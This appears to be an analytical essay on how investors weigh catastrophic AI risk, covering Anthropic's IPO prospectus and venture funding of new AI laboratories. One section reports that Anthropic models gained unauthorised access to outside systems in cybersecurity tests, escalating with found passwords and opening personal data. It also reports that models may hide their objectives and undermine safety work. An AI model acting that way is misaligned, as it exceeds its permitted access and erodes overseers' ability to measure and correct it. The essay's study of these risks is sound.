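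Fixed obligations can make shareholders even less cautious. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company also warns that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). If a laboratory had committed so much that a year's pause would bankrupt it, its shareholders would lose everything by pausing and could lose no more than that by carrying on, so a reckless release would not add to their possible losses. Anthropic isn't close to this position, since Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand, but a company can reach it if growth is slower than expected.

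Because Anthropic must consider more than profit, its directors could pay for the $150 billion measure and defend the decision in court. But Delaware law doesn't require them to, and it lets only stockholders with a large enough holding, not members of the public, sue over how directors balance profit against other interests.

### Owners who own everything

Many shareholders own small stakes in many companies through pension funds and index funds. James Hawley and Andrew Williams, who studied institutional investors, called a very large, diversified investor a universal owner. When one company harms others, such an investor bears part of the loss because it owns shares in those companies too. Madison Condon, a legal scholar, argued in 2020 that large fund managers could gain financially by making the oil companies they own cut emissions, since climate change would damage the rest of their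 holdings.

The argument holds in the example if $20 trillion of the $100 trillion in damage would fall on other listed companies. An investor with 1% of every listed company would pay $1.5 billion towards the safety measure and gain $11 billion on average, so this investor would want the laboratory to buy it. Universal owners also have less reason to encourage a race. If they own shares in every competing laboratory, they gain little when one beats another, and they lose if competition makes all the laboratories careless.

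Yet universal owners still don't count $80 trillion of the damage, which consists of lost lives, wages, homes and public property. Much of this loss would be borne by people with no investments. Universal owners would pay at most $1.1 trillion to reduce the risk by five percentage points. If that required an industry-wide delay that cost listed companies $2 trillion, they would vote against it, even though society would gain a net $3.1 trillion.

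The people with most influence over a young laboratory are rarely universal owners. A venture capital firm with 5% of the laboratory would favour the measure only if it also owned at least 0.25% of every other listed company. If those companies were worth $100 trillion in total, a 0.25% stake would be worth $250 billion. Founders and employees often have most of their wealth in one firm. At Anthropic, the co-founders could outvote every pension fund on most matters.

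Index fund managers also have little incentive to investigate a laboratory's safety work. A manager who charges 0.03% a year would earn about $3 million a year in extra fees from an $11 billion gain, which wouldn't pay for much investigation. Extinction would wipe out a universal owner's entire portfolio, but the owner's financial loss is limited to the value of that portfolio, and diversification doesn't make the owner count the lives of people who aren't its clients.

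### How much danger growth is worth

Society might not choose to eliminate the danger either, if that meant giving up AI's benefits. Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford, examined this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year that society uses it. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has reached.

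Jones starts from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, which implies that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. In his model, society should stop using the AI when the multiple equals the growth rate divided by the extinction risk. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, that happens when the multiple reaches ten.

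How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and at 3, a quarter as much.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
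| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

A seemingly technical choice thus moves the acceptable risk of extinction from one in fifty to one in three. The answer also depends on the annual risk. If that were 2% instead of 1%, a society with a risk aversion of 1 should never start, because the stopping point would be five and people are already at six.

The model also limits how much risk founders can justify by promising unlimited benefits. At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would raise well-being by only a sixth, which could justify a one-off gamble with at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. But Jones finds that cautious people should accept much more risk if AI also cuts death rates, because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is in years of life. A promise of cures is therefore a better argument for accepting danger than a promise of riches, provided that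 AI delivers the cures and that a slower programme wouldn't.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead examines how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up to avoid the risk. The planner would give up a substantial share even when the long-run chance of extinction looks almost negligible, especially if the planner is patient and AI brings fast growth, because there is then more to lose. Hopes for AI can therefore support spending on safety, as they did with the shareholders who came to believe in $3 trillion.

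### Looking for danger in market prices

Extinction risk can't change relative share prices much, but it should affect how people weigh the present against the future. Someone who might not be alive in ten years has less reason to save. In a standard economic approximation, the real (after-inflation) interest rate is the sum of impatience, growth multiplied by risk aversion, and the annual chance of extinction.

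With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and a risk aversion of 1, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people come to expect 10% growth from AI, or if they expect growth to stay at 2% but see an 8% chance of extinction every year. A high interest rate could therefore be a sign that savers expect something enormous from AI, but it wouldn't show whether they expect rapid growth or extinction.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that markets expected neither outcome soon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited the same evidence. In May 2023 the one-year real interest rate was 1.2%, which the paper called "utterly at odds with AGI being developed in the next 20 years". The 30-year rate was 1.6%, and share prices also looked normal.

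Those rates are decent evidence of what savers believed but a poor forecast of what would happen. Few investors in 2023 behaved as if they saw Anthropic's later growth coming. Anyone who did see it could not easily correct the market, because a bet on interest rates 20 years ahead ties up money for a long time and is worthless if the pessimists turn out to be right.

Fear may raise the price of AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that value AI shares as a hedge against the singularity, a sudden leap in AI that would otherwise leave them worse off. If the leap has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and no chance of killing everyone, AI shares trade at about 15.5 times their dividend and other shares at about 11 times theirs. At 1% a year, AI shares are twice as expensive as other shares relative to their dividends.

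Extinction risk shrinks this premium, because the hedge is worthless if everyone dies, but the effect can be tiny. If the leap has a 0.1% annual chance, raising the chance that it kills everyone from zero to 20% lowers the price of AI shares only from 10.4 times the dividend to 10.2. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how a worker who fears losing a job to AI might sensibly buy shares in the company whose AI would take it. Everyone else would see the purchase as a sign of optimism.

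### Anthropic's 69,800 words on risk

Anthropic's prospectus is the first in which a leading AGI company had to describe the dangers of its work to public investors. Mills counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. Ortutay puts it at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, though other press counts differ by a few pages. The length of a risk section is weak evidence of danger, since Quantinuum's is also long and its computers are not expected to threaten human survival. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, observed that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

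In the sentence of its SEC filing that attracted most attention, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). With this careful wording, the company reports the worry without quite stating it as its own, and Mowshowitz complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. Dario Amodei has been much more direct, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

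Anthropic is more specific about losing oversight of its own models. Nolan quotes its warning that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. The models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, highlights Anthropic's statement that it may not notice until afterwards that development has accelerated.

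In an amended filing a week later, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Rijo. The definition comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it should strengthen its safeguards.

The filing also describes past incidents in which four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Mills adds that Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight.

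Nearly all these dangers appear in the document as threats to the business. Even a disaster at another laboratory is included because public backlash and regulation might follow. The document also lists caution as a risk. Anthropic tells investors that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if a model needs more testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relations. A shareholder interested only in profit could reasonably see both the safety measure and the accident it prevents as the same kind of risk.

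### What the share price can't show

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, in an initial public offering (IPO) of 980 million shares at $83 each. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the first trades were at $111.50 and the shares closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offer price, which made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a value of $1.3 trillion at the same closing price. The two values imply about 18.0 billion and 13.4 billion shares, so the sources presumably counted different sets of shares.

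The rise came on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day, the shares were back at about $86 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*). They then fell as low as $73.85 before recovering to around $110 on 1 December (Scott 2026, *Anthropic (NASDAQ: ANT) Stock's 49% Rebound Puts It At Center Of AI Market Debate*). Based on the larger share count, that recovery added about $650 billion to the company's value in under two weeks. No plausible news about human extinction could account for the gain. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats 2026) calls these "whiplash weeks" the wrong way to judge the offering.

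A calmer market wouldn't reveal buyers' beliefs about catastrophe either. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Ignoring the time value of money, that figure is the company's value if things go well multiplied by the chance that they do, and many combinations of the two give the same result.

| Chance that the shares become worthless | Value needed otherwise |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1.5 trillion |
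| 10% | $1.67 trillion |
| 25% | $2 trillion |
| 50% | $3 trillion |

Someone who accepts Amodei's most pessimistic figure and someone who thinks AI poses no danger could therefore pay the same price for the shares. A modest disagreement about profits can easily mask their disagreement about extinction. The chance in the left-hand column could also come from something other than a catastrophe, such as a better model from OpenAI that leaves the shares worth very little.

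The price also reflects the views of enthusiasts more than those of the average person. Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares, so it needed only enough buyers for those. People who found the risk unacceptable could stay away, but that has little effect on the price once there are enough buyers. They could also bet against the shares by selling borrowed ones, but a person who thinks AI will kill everyone wouldn't expect to be alive to spend the profit.

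Some shareholders never judged the danger. *Anthropic Is Riding High On Wall Street After its IPO* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the company will join the Nasdaq-100 index less than a month after listing, and funds that track the index will then have to hold its shares. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares on offer were for individual investors. Some of them may have wanted to own part of a famous company. The supply of shares also affects the price. In *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, Moadel (2026) expects the price to depend partly on when lock-ups expire. These agreements stop insiders from selling for a time after an offering.

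Prices could be more informative about smaller disasters, which leave winners and losers. If Anthropic's shares fell sharply after one of its models caused serious damage, while other software companies' shares held steady, that would show investors expect somebody to make the company pay. If the shares hardly moved, investors either doubted that or had already allowed for such accidents in the price.

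### Whom disclosure protects

Companies warn investors about the risks of buying their shares because, under US securities law, leaving out a danger invites lawsuits, while adding one more has almost no downside. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires a short summary when the risk section exceeds 15 pages, which suggests roughly how long it wanted these sections to be. Anthropic's is six times that length and includes a warning that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

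Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research takes a kinder view, telling Ortutay that clear disclosure lets people decide whether to invest in such a company. Research on annual reports partly supports him. In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that riskier firms described more risks, that firms wrote most about the kinds of risk they actually faced, and that investors took notice. But in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Anne Beatty and colleagues (2019) found that markets responded less to such disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis, which would be consistent with firms filling them with boilerplate for fear of lawsuits.

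Anthropic's filing contains both kinds of material. The account of four models breaking into other organisations' systems is useful because an investor can ask what has changed since and whether it has happened again. The admission about insurance is also useful. Attentive buyers learned almost nothing new from the sentence on existential risk, since Amodei had already been giving probabilities in public. An investor would learn more from the company's own estimate of the danger, or from knowing which test results would make it stop training a model.

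Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that even a perfect prospectus would focus on the wrong question. Anthropic, he says, describes the losses AI could cause its shareholders but omits the harm its products could do to everyone else. His research group keeps a register of 103 AI risks, with cases including a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in passing and does not mention deskilling. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to third parties and who has the time and authority to overrule an AI system.

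The worked example supports his complaint. Telling shareholders about the $100 trillion loss wouldn't make them buy the safety measure, because the loss wouldn't be theirs. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Amodei after the filing shows how easily losses to investors get confused with losses to the public. Direct Message News quotes her demand for more scrutiny before the company's risks "become intertwined with the public capital markets". That scrutiny would protect people's retirement savings but do little for people without savings.

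A Public Risk Statement would give information to the regulators, courts and voters who can make a company pay for harm to others. Chakravorti's register is less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe. It draws on investigations, court proceedings and reports about AI's effects so far, so it has the least evidence about the worst possible outcomes. A company could honestly describe its past effects on workers and customers and still tell the public nothing about the chance of losing control of its next model. To help the public judge that chance, the statement would need estimates of future danger from people who don't own shares in the company.

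A second prospectus would help readers distinguish information from legal protection. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026), written in October, reports that OpenAI had also filed a confidential draft by June and that its offering was now likely in 2027. If OpenAI's prospectus contains nearly the same sentence about extinction as Anthropic's, readers can treat that sentence as standard wording. Differences in the accidents reported, the limits on insurance or the estimate of the danger would give investors something to compare.

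## How investors judge unproven claims

The venture firms that Ineffable Intelligence approached in early 2026 had far less to read than buyers of Anthropic's shares, who had a 335-page prospectus. David Silver pitched one firm over Zoom for half an hour, without slides or a written memo. He described digital environments in which AI would learn without human data, and ended by saying that AI could even go into toasters. Although that firm was unpersuaded, according to 虎嗅网's *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026), the Chinese version of a Forbes article, other firms invested $1.1 billion.

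The investors didn't need to think that Silver would probably succeed. A venture fund can make good money by backing promises it expects to fail, as long as the occasional success is large enough and the fund doesn't pay too much for its shares.

### One winner and nine losers

Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of ten start-ups. It thinks each has a 10% chance of returning 50 times the money and a 90% chance of returning nothing. If one succeeds and the other nine fail, the fund gets back $500 million, five times the $100 million it invested.

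Backing a failure costs the fund $10 million, while turning away the winner costs it $490 million in profit, as much as 49 failures. Investors remember the winners they turned away. Bessemer Venture Partners, for example, keeps a public list of famous companies it declined to fund, including Google and Airbnb.

A founder only has to persuade a venture capital fund that success is possible and would be enormous. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms, who on average told their backers to expect 3.5 times their money. A start-up with a 7% chance of returning 50 times the investment would meet that target on average.

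Luck matters a great deal in a portfolio like this. Even if the fund has judged every company correctly, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten succeeds. With 30 companies the chance falls to 4%, but only if they succeed or fail independently. AGI laboratories may not, because many of them could fail together if customers lose interest in AI or one rival takes most of the market.

The price also matters. If competition between investors makes the shares five times as expensive, the same winner returns ten times the money invested in it instead of 50, and the fund only gets its $100 million back. At ten times the original price, the fund loses half its money. In October 2025 a senior venture capitalist complained that start-ups with about $5 million in annual recurring revenue were asking for valuations above $500 million, roughly double what they would have got at the peak of the 2021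 boom. He said the market was investing "as if all these companies are outliers", in a Financial Times article reproduced in IEEE ComSoc's *FT* (2025).

Investors who bought into Ineffable at its headline valuation of $5.1 billion need the company to reach $51 billion to cover nine failed investments of the same size, or $102 billion if later funding rounds halve their share. Both are high targets for a company with no product. But Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If Ineffable had a 0.6% chance of growing that large, its investors would break even on average, even with their share halved, and few people can say with confidence that the chance is lower. According to the Forbes article, some funds that missed OpenAI and Anthropic see the neolabs as another chance and will pay a high price for it. Some may also hope to sell their shares to more enthusiastic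 investors before anyone knows whether the technology works.

Actual venture portfolios seem less extreme than the example. The venture capitalists in the survey reported that 9% of their past exits returned more than ten times the investment and another 12% returned between five and ten times, while only 24% lost money. Respondents may remember their successes better than their failures, although the rates of public listings they reported were close to those in a commercial database.

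### What venture capitalists say they look for

NBER's digest *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* summarizes a survey of venture capital firms conducted between November 2015 and March 2016. The average firm considered 200 companies a year and invested in four. Asked which factor mattered most in choosing them, 47% of firms named the management team, 13% the product, 10% the business model and 1% the valuation. Investors were therefore backing people over products long before the neolabs.

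How much weight investors give a company's team depends on what else they can examine. Among investors who specialised in information technology, 50% ranked the team as the most important factor and 12% the product. Among healthcare specialists, 32% ranked the team first and 34% the product. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has judged the results of its trials, which may be why healthcare investors pay more attention to the product.

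In *Attracting Early Stage Investors* (2017), Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws tested whether a good team attracts investors by randomly varying the information about start-ups in emails to investors on the website AngelList. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founders, but not to information about the company's progress or its existing backers.

Many venture capitalists also said they relied little on calculation. In the survey, 44% of respondents said they often made investment decisions by gut feeling, and 31% of early-stage investors didn't forecast a company's cash flows at all. Skipping forecasts may have been sensible, since only 28% of the companies they had backed met their projections. More than 90% of respondents thought that unicorns, private companies valued at over $1 billion, were overvalued, and those who had invested in unicorns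 were just as likely to think so as those who hadn't.

When asked what explained their results, 96% of respondents mentioned the team as a reason for their successes and 92% as a reason for their failures. The team may really decide the outcome, but it is also easy to praise or blame once the outcome is known. Hu and Ma, who studied pitches, cite research on start-ups' life cycles which argued that investors should give more weight to the business.

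### Good stories and good delivery

If investors decide partly on impressions, founders should gain from telling a better story. Martens, Jennings and Jennings (2007), in *Do the stories they tell get them the money they need?*, examined every prospectus for an initial public offering in three high-tech industries from 1996 to 2000. They found that the narrative was related to firms' success in raising capital, even after controlling for other known influences. They looked at whether the firm presented an identity people could understand, how it explained how its plans would work, and how it connected itself to wider developments.

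The last of these is unusually easy for an AGI company because it can connect itself to nearly everything. But those prospectuses date from the dotcom boom, when investors were exceptionally fond of stories. A firm with a sound plan may also find it easier to describe that plan clearly.

Prospectuses also rely on stories for a legal reason. American law gives listed companies some protection if their forecasts turn out wrong, but not in an initial public offering. Many firms therefore leave forecasts out of the prospectus, so *Finding an Alternative Path IPO Business Model Targets* (Alhusaini, Blankspoor and colleagues, 2025) looks for them in the slides that companies show to large investors. Investors who see only the prospectus may read the company's narrative without seeing its forecasts.

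Investors can respond to a founder's manner as well as to the story. Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, collected 1,139 videos, with a median length of 68 seconds, that start-ups made between 2010 and 2019 when applying to five American accelerators, which give young companies training and a small investment. Software rated the speakers' faces, voices and words, and Hu and Ma combined the ratings into one measure of how positive, warm and passionate each pitch was. The accelerators funded 12.3% of the most positive fifth of pitches and 6.1% of the least positive fifth. Founders who talked more about their own ability tended to do worse.

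Among the start-ups that won funding, those with more positive pitches later hired fewer people, were less likely to raise venture capital and were less likely to survive. Investors may have set a lower standard for enthusiastic founders, so this doesn't show that enthusiasm harms a company. If investors fund a dull speaker only when the business seems to have a 20% chance of success, but accept 10% from a passionate one, the passionate founders they fund will fail more often on average.

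To see why investors might favor positive pitches, Hu and Ma showed ten of the videos to each of 102 management students at Yale. The students had taken a class in entrepreneurial finance and could earn extra credit by picking well. They expected start-ups with more positive pitches to be more likely to survive, but those start-ups were less likely to. Hu and Ma attribute about 82% of the effect of delivery to such mistaken beliefs and the rest to a preference for positive people. But the founders wrote their own pitches, so the enthusiastic videos may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

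Accelerators invested only $20,000 to $150,000 in each company, and a firm putting $200 million into a laboratory will ask for more evidence than a one-minute video. Silver's pitch also suggests that a founder with a famous record does not need a polished delivery.

### When gut feeling works

Laura Huang and Jone Pearce reached a more favorable conclusion about investors' instincts in *Managing the Unknowable* (2015). They studied angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into very young companies, in this case usually $10,000 to $20,000 at a time. The angels expected to lose money on most of their investments and were looking for the rare one that would be extremely profitable. They combined formal analysis with their feeling about the founder, and when the two conflicted, they followed the feeling.

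Huang and Pearce showed angel investors recordings from three leading American pitch competitions and asked whether they would invest. They report in *Gut feeling plays an important role in early-stage investors’ decisions* (LSE Business Review, 2016) that the investors' feelings about the founders predicted which companies would be big successes four years later. In *The Role of Investor Gut Feel in Managing Complexity and Extreme Risk* (2018), Huang argued that this feeling isn't a rapid, unconscious impulse.

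These results are compatible with Hu and Ma's. Most start-ups in the accelerator study were too young to have gone public or been bought, so Hu and Ma could not properly test whether passionate founders produce more of the rare big successes. Experienced angels may also be responding to subtler signals than smiling. But Huang and Pearce counted any acquisition as a success, and several venture capitalists told Gompers and colleagues that many acquisitions are really failures. If likeable founders find buyers for struggling start-ups more easily, gut feeling could predict acquisitions without predicting profits.

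Investors will have trouble learning from their own records whether their instincts are good. A firm that makes four investments a year makes 40 in a decade. If 15% of its choices become big winners, it can expect six, whereas a firm with a 10% success rate can expect four. Luck could easily give the second firm more winners than the first. In any case, only 11% of firms in the survey analysed their past investments quantitatively.

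### Paying in stages

Investors can fund a project in stages, so they don't have to judge its promise correctly at the start. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 20% chance of being worth $400 million. It is worth $80 million on average, so paying for all of it at once would lose $20 million on average. But if the first $10 million pays for an experiment, investors can keep the other $90 million when the results are bad.

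| What the first experiment does | Average profit or loss |
|---|---|
| Weeds out every bad project | $52 million profit |
| Weeds out half the bad projects | $16 million profit |
| Weeds out none | $20 million loss |

Funding a project in stages can make an unlikely promise worth backing, but only if investors learn something from the first stage. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, compares neolabs with biotechnology companies in a report that appears in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Both spend years on research before they have anything to sell, but biotechnology companies pass through laboratory work, three phases of clinical trials and a regulator's decision. Each step has a defined goal, and investors can reprice the company when the step succeeds or fails. Neolabs have no such sequence. A neolab can report a better score on a benchmark, but it may have chosen the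 benchmark itself, and no regulator decides whether the result counts.

Leonis also explains why venture capitalists accept this. They had mostly given up on expensive technologies in the 2010s because software was cheaper to test and customers reacted within months. OpenAI and Anthropic then seemed to show that a research laboratory could turn a breakthrough into sales almost as quickly as a software company. Investors could now hope for discoveries like those in biotechnology without the long wait for revenue. Leonis counted 119 neolabs, which had raised a total of $94.3 billion since 2024, but most had no revenue yet.

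### Two prices for the same company

Ineffable raised its money in two parts, but the split wasn't meant to give investors time to see a result, since Silver can hardly have tested his method in the month or so between them. Forbes found in company filings that Sequoia and others first invested $11 million at a valuation of about $55 million before the new money. Investors including Sequoia, Lightspeed and Index then invested $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion before the new money, more than 70 times the earlier valuation.

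An investor who buys shares at both prices pays a much lower average price than the announced valuation suggests. Suppose a firm invested $10 million at the first price and $240 million at the second. The $10 million would buy about 15% of the company, which the second sale of shares would dilute to about 12%. The $240 million would buy another 4.7%. The firm would own nearly 17% for $250 million, which implies a valuation of $1.5 billion for the whole company. Anyone who saw only the announcement would think the firm had valued it at $5.1 billion.

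This practice can hurt new employees, whose share options usually let them buy at a price based on the company's recent value. Those who join after the announcement may profit only if the company's value grows well beyond the headline figure. Brendan Foody, who runs the AI company Mercor, called the practice a scam and named it after Sequoia, though he said leading firms commonly do it. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, replied that the criticism was unfair because the later investors had freely offered the higher price.

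Gimlet Labs, which works on running AI models efficiently, is another case. It raised $300 million in three parts at a valuation of about $3 billion, 16 times its previous one, according to The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy*. Leonis found that strong demand for one funding round can become an argument for a higher price in the next. When that happens, a rising valuation reflects what earlier investors believed and gives a new investor little information about the laboratory.

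### Control over the company

Investors can also protect themselves with a liquidation preference, a contract term that entitles them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything when the company is sold. If the $1.1 billion invested in Ineffable carried a standard preference and the company later sold for $1.1 billion, those investors would get all their money back, while the founders and employees could get nothing. This is another reason a headline valuation can exaggerate what investors think the ordinary shares are worth.

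Board seats let investors question the founder's account of progress, refuse to approve a new plan or replace the chief executive. Gompers and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only about a third of venture-backed companies still had a founder in charge when they went public. They also asked investors to rate their willingness to negotiate over board control, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). Healthcare specialists averaged −43 and information technology specialists −8, so the investors most likely to fund an AI laboratory were already much more willing than healthcare investors to negotiate over control.

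Some neolab investors have given up nearly all control. Mira Murati, the founder of Thinking Machines Lab, has one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined, according to Future Nexus. The article quotes Robin Wigglesworth of the Financial Times, who was alarmed that investors would give $2 billion to a founder with no disclosed product or strategy and "bake in zero control". In China, Lin Junyang, who had led Alibaba's Qwen models, controls about 88% of a company he registered in May 2026. By August the company was valued at about $2 billion, though it had no product.

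One argument for leaving founders in control is that an investor who knows less about the research than the founder could stop a good project after a disappointing year, and AGI research will probably have such years. But if the founder has control and also receives all the money at the start, investors can't stop a bad project.

### Founders' records in place of customers

The average firm in the survey spent 118 hours on due diligence, the checks an investor makes before committing money, and called ten references. Investors in an ordinary start-up would make some of those calls to customers, but neolab investors have to ask former colleagues about the founder's work at a previous laboratory instead.

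虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) counts at least nine AI companies that reached a valuation of $1 billion within six months of their founding in 2026, and describes due diligence on them as little more than reading the founders' CVs. Only one of them, a robot-hand maker that had delivered 8,000 hands, was profitable. When Flapping Airplanes first looked for money, its co-founder Ben Spector had no traditional pitch deck, no idea for a hit product and no plan to earn anything soon, according to The Lowdown Blog (2026). Kotite and Rosenberg, partners at the AI investor Radical Ventures, write in *The Rise of NeoLabs* that the people Safe Superintelligence had assembled mattered more than what it had demonstrated.

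A founder's record is evidence of ability. Before leaving Alibaba, Lin helped build models that people downloaded over a billion times, which makes it more likely that he can run a team, recruit good researchers and train a large model. But a record helps investors tell strong researchers from weak ones much more than it helps them choose between strong researchers who disagree. Silver and other distinguished founders are pursuing different methods. If ten such founders each back a different method and only one method works, nine will be wrong despite their excellent records.

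The researchers may also leave. *AI is going back to the lab* reports that prominent researchers have left new laboratories for large technology companies, some of which offer more than $100 million to recruit them. An investor in a drug company still has a stake in its patents if the chief scientist resigns. Contracts can make founders earn their shares over several years, but this does little to keep someone who can earn as much elsewhere.

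In more established markets, industry analysts also check suppliers' claims. Pollock and Williams study analysts who compare suppliers within a category and can ask customers whether a product does what its maker promised. Few neolabs have customers, and venture firms are doing some of the analysts' work. Both Leonis and Radical have published surveys of the neolabs, and Radical led Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion round, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Investors may know the field better than anyone, but they also benefit when other people take a category seriously.

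### Suppliers and governments

Etzioni's *The virgin unicorns* lists AI laboratories that have raised about $30 billion at a combined valuation of about $127 billion without a product on general sale. Nvidia appears repeatedly among their backers and had also invested in four of the nine companies that became unicorns within six months. AMD, a rival chipmaker, had invested in three. The two chipmakers can profit even when a promise fails, so they judge it differently from a venture fund.

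Suppose a chip-maker invests $1 billion in a laboratory, which spends $800 million of it on the company's chips. If the chip-maker earns 60 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it gets $480 million back straight away. Its shares in the laboratory then need to return only $520 million for it to break even, whereas a venture fund would need the full $1 billion. The chip-maker has this advantage only if its investment leads to extra sales. When chips are scarce, it could have sold them to another buyer and earned the $480 million without investing, though it might still invest to keep the laboratory from using a rival's chips.

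When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud. According to the Forbes article, such strategic investors are less sensitive to price and often provide chips or cloud services along with their money.

Suppliers sometimes invest in stages too, but their milestones may not measure research progress. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, releasing money as each gigawatt of computing capacity came into use. OpenAI could meet those milestones by installing Nvidia's equipment, even if its models had not improved.

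Other investors may take a supplier's investment as a technical endorsement, with some reason, since Nvidia's engineers understand AI research better than most fund managers do. But an outsider can't tell how much of the investment reflects confidence in the laboratory and how much is a way to sell chips. The worked example also leaves out the risk that the supplier will lose both its investments and its customers if many laboratories run out of money at the same time.

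Governments may invest for reasons other than profit, such as keeping researchers in the country, having an AI developer that foreign powers can't cut off, or attracting laboratories and data centres. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund could count Ineffable as a partial success if the company trained a generation of researchers in London, even if it never made a profit. Some state-owned investors are closer to ordinary funds. Singapore's state-owned Temasek, which has invested in Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs, manages its portfolio for financial returns.

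| Investor | What can make a failed laboratory worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Venture fund | A very large win elsewhere in the portfolio |
| Chip or cloud supplier | Orders, and keeping customers from rivals |
| Government fund | Skills, jobs and national independence |

Leonis expects each of these kinds of money to end up in the laboratories that suit it. Until then, investors in a funding round that includes all three can seem to agree about the technology when they have only agreed to buy the shares.

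### Who checks for catastrophe

Ordinary due diligence will catch some dangers. An investor has good reason to ask whether a product leaks private data or breaks the law, since either could destroy the company. Harm that would fall on people outside the fund matters less to it. Gompers and colleagues surveyed investors about eight factors that might influence an investment, from the team to the valuation. Harm to outsiders wasn't on the list, so the survey can't show whether investors think about it.

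In 2021 Amnesty International examined 50 large venture firms and three accelerators, and found only one whose human rights checks might meet United Nations standards. In November 2023 over 35 venture firms signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI, drawn up by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs. The commitments include encouraging their companies to forecast risks and test products for safety. Radical Ventures has also published a framework for assessing such risks in AI start-ups. An investor could follow these documents carefully without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, although they are broad enough to cover one.

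Investors have no model to test when a laboratory hasn't built anything, so they would have to examine its plans. They could ask which results would make it stop training, who could overrule the founder and whether outside experts would see dangerous results. They could also write the answers into the contract. A fund could release its second $500 million only after independent evaluators had tested the laboratory's safeguards, much as Nvidia can tie its payments to gigawatts of computing capacity.

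Competition discourages investors from asking for this. In the survey, 55% of information technology investors said pressure from other investors was important in setting a valuation. A founder with several offers can choose the one with the fewest conditions. Investors may also use what influence they have to protect the business. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, although Microsoft had no seat on the board, and he was back within five days. The dispute was not clearly about safety, but a director who wanted to stop a dangerous project would have to expect similar pressure.

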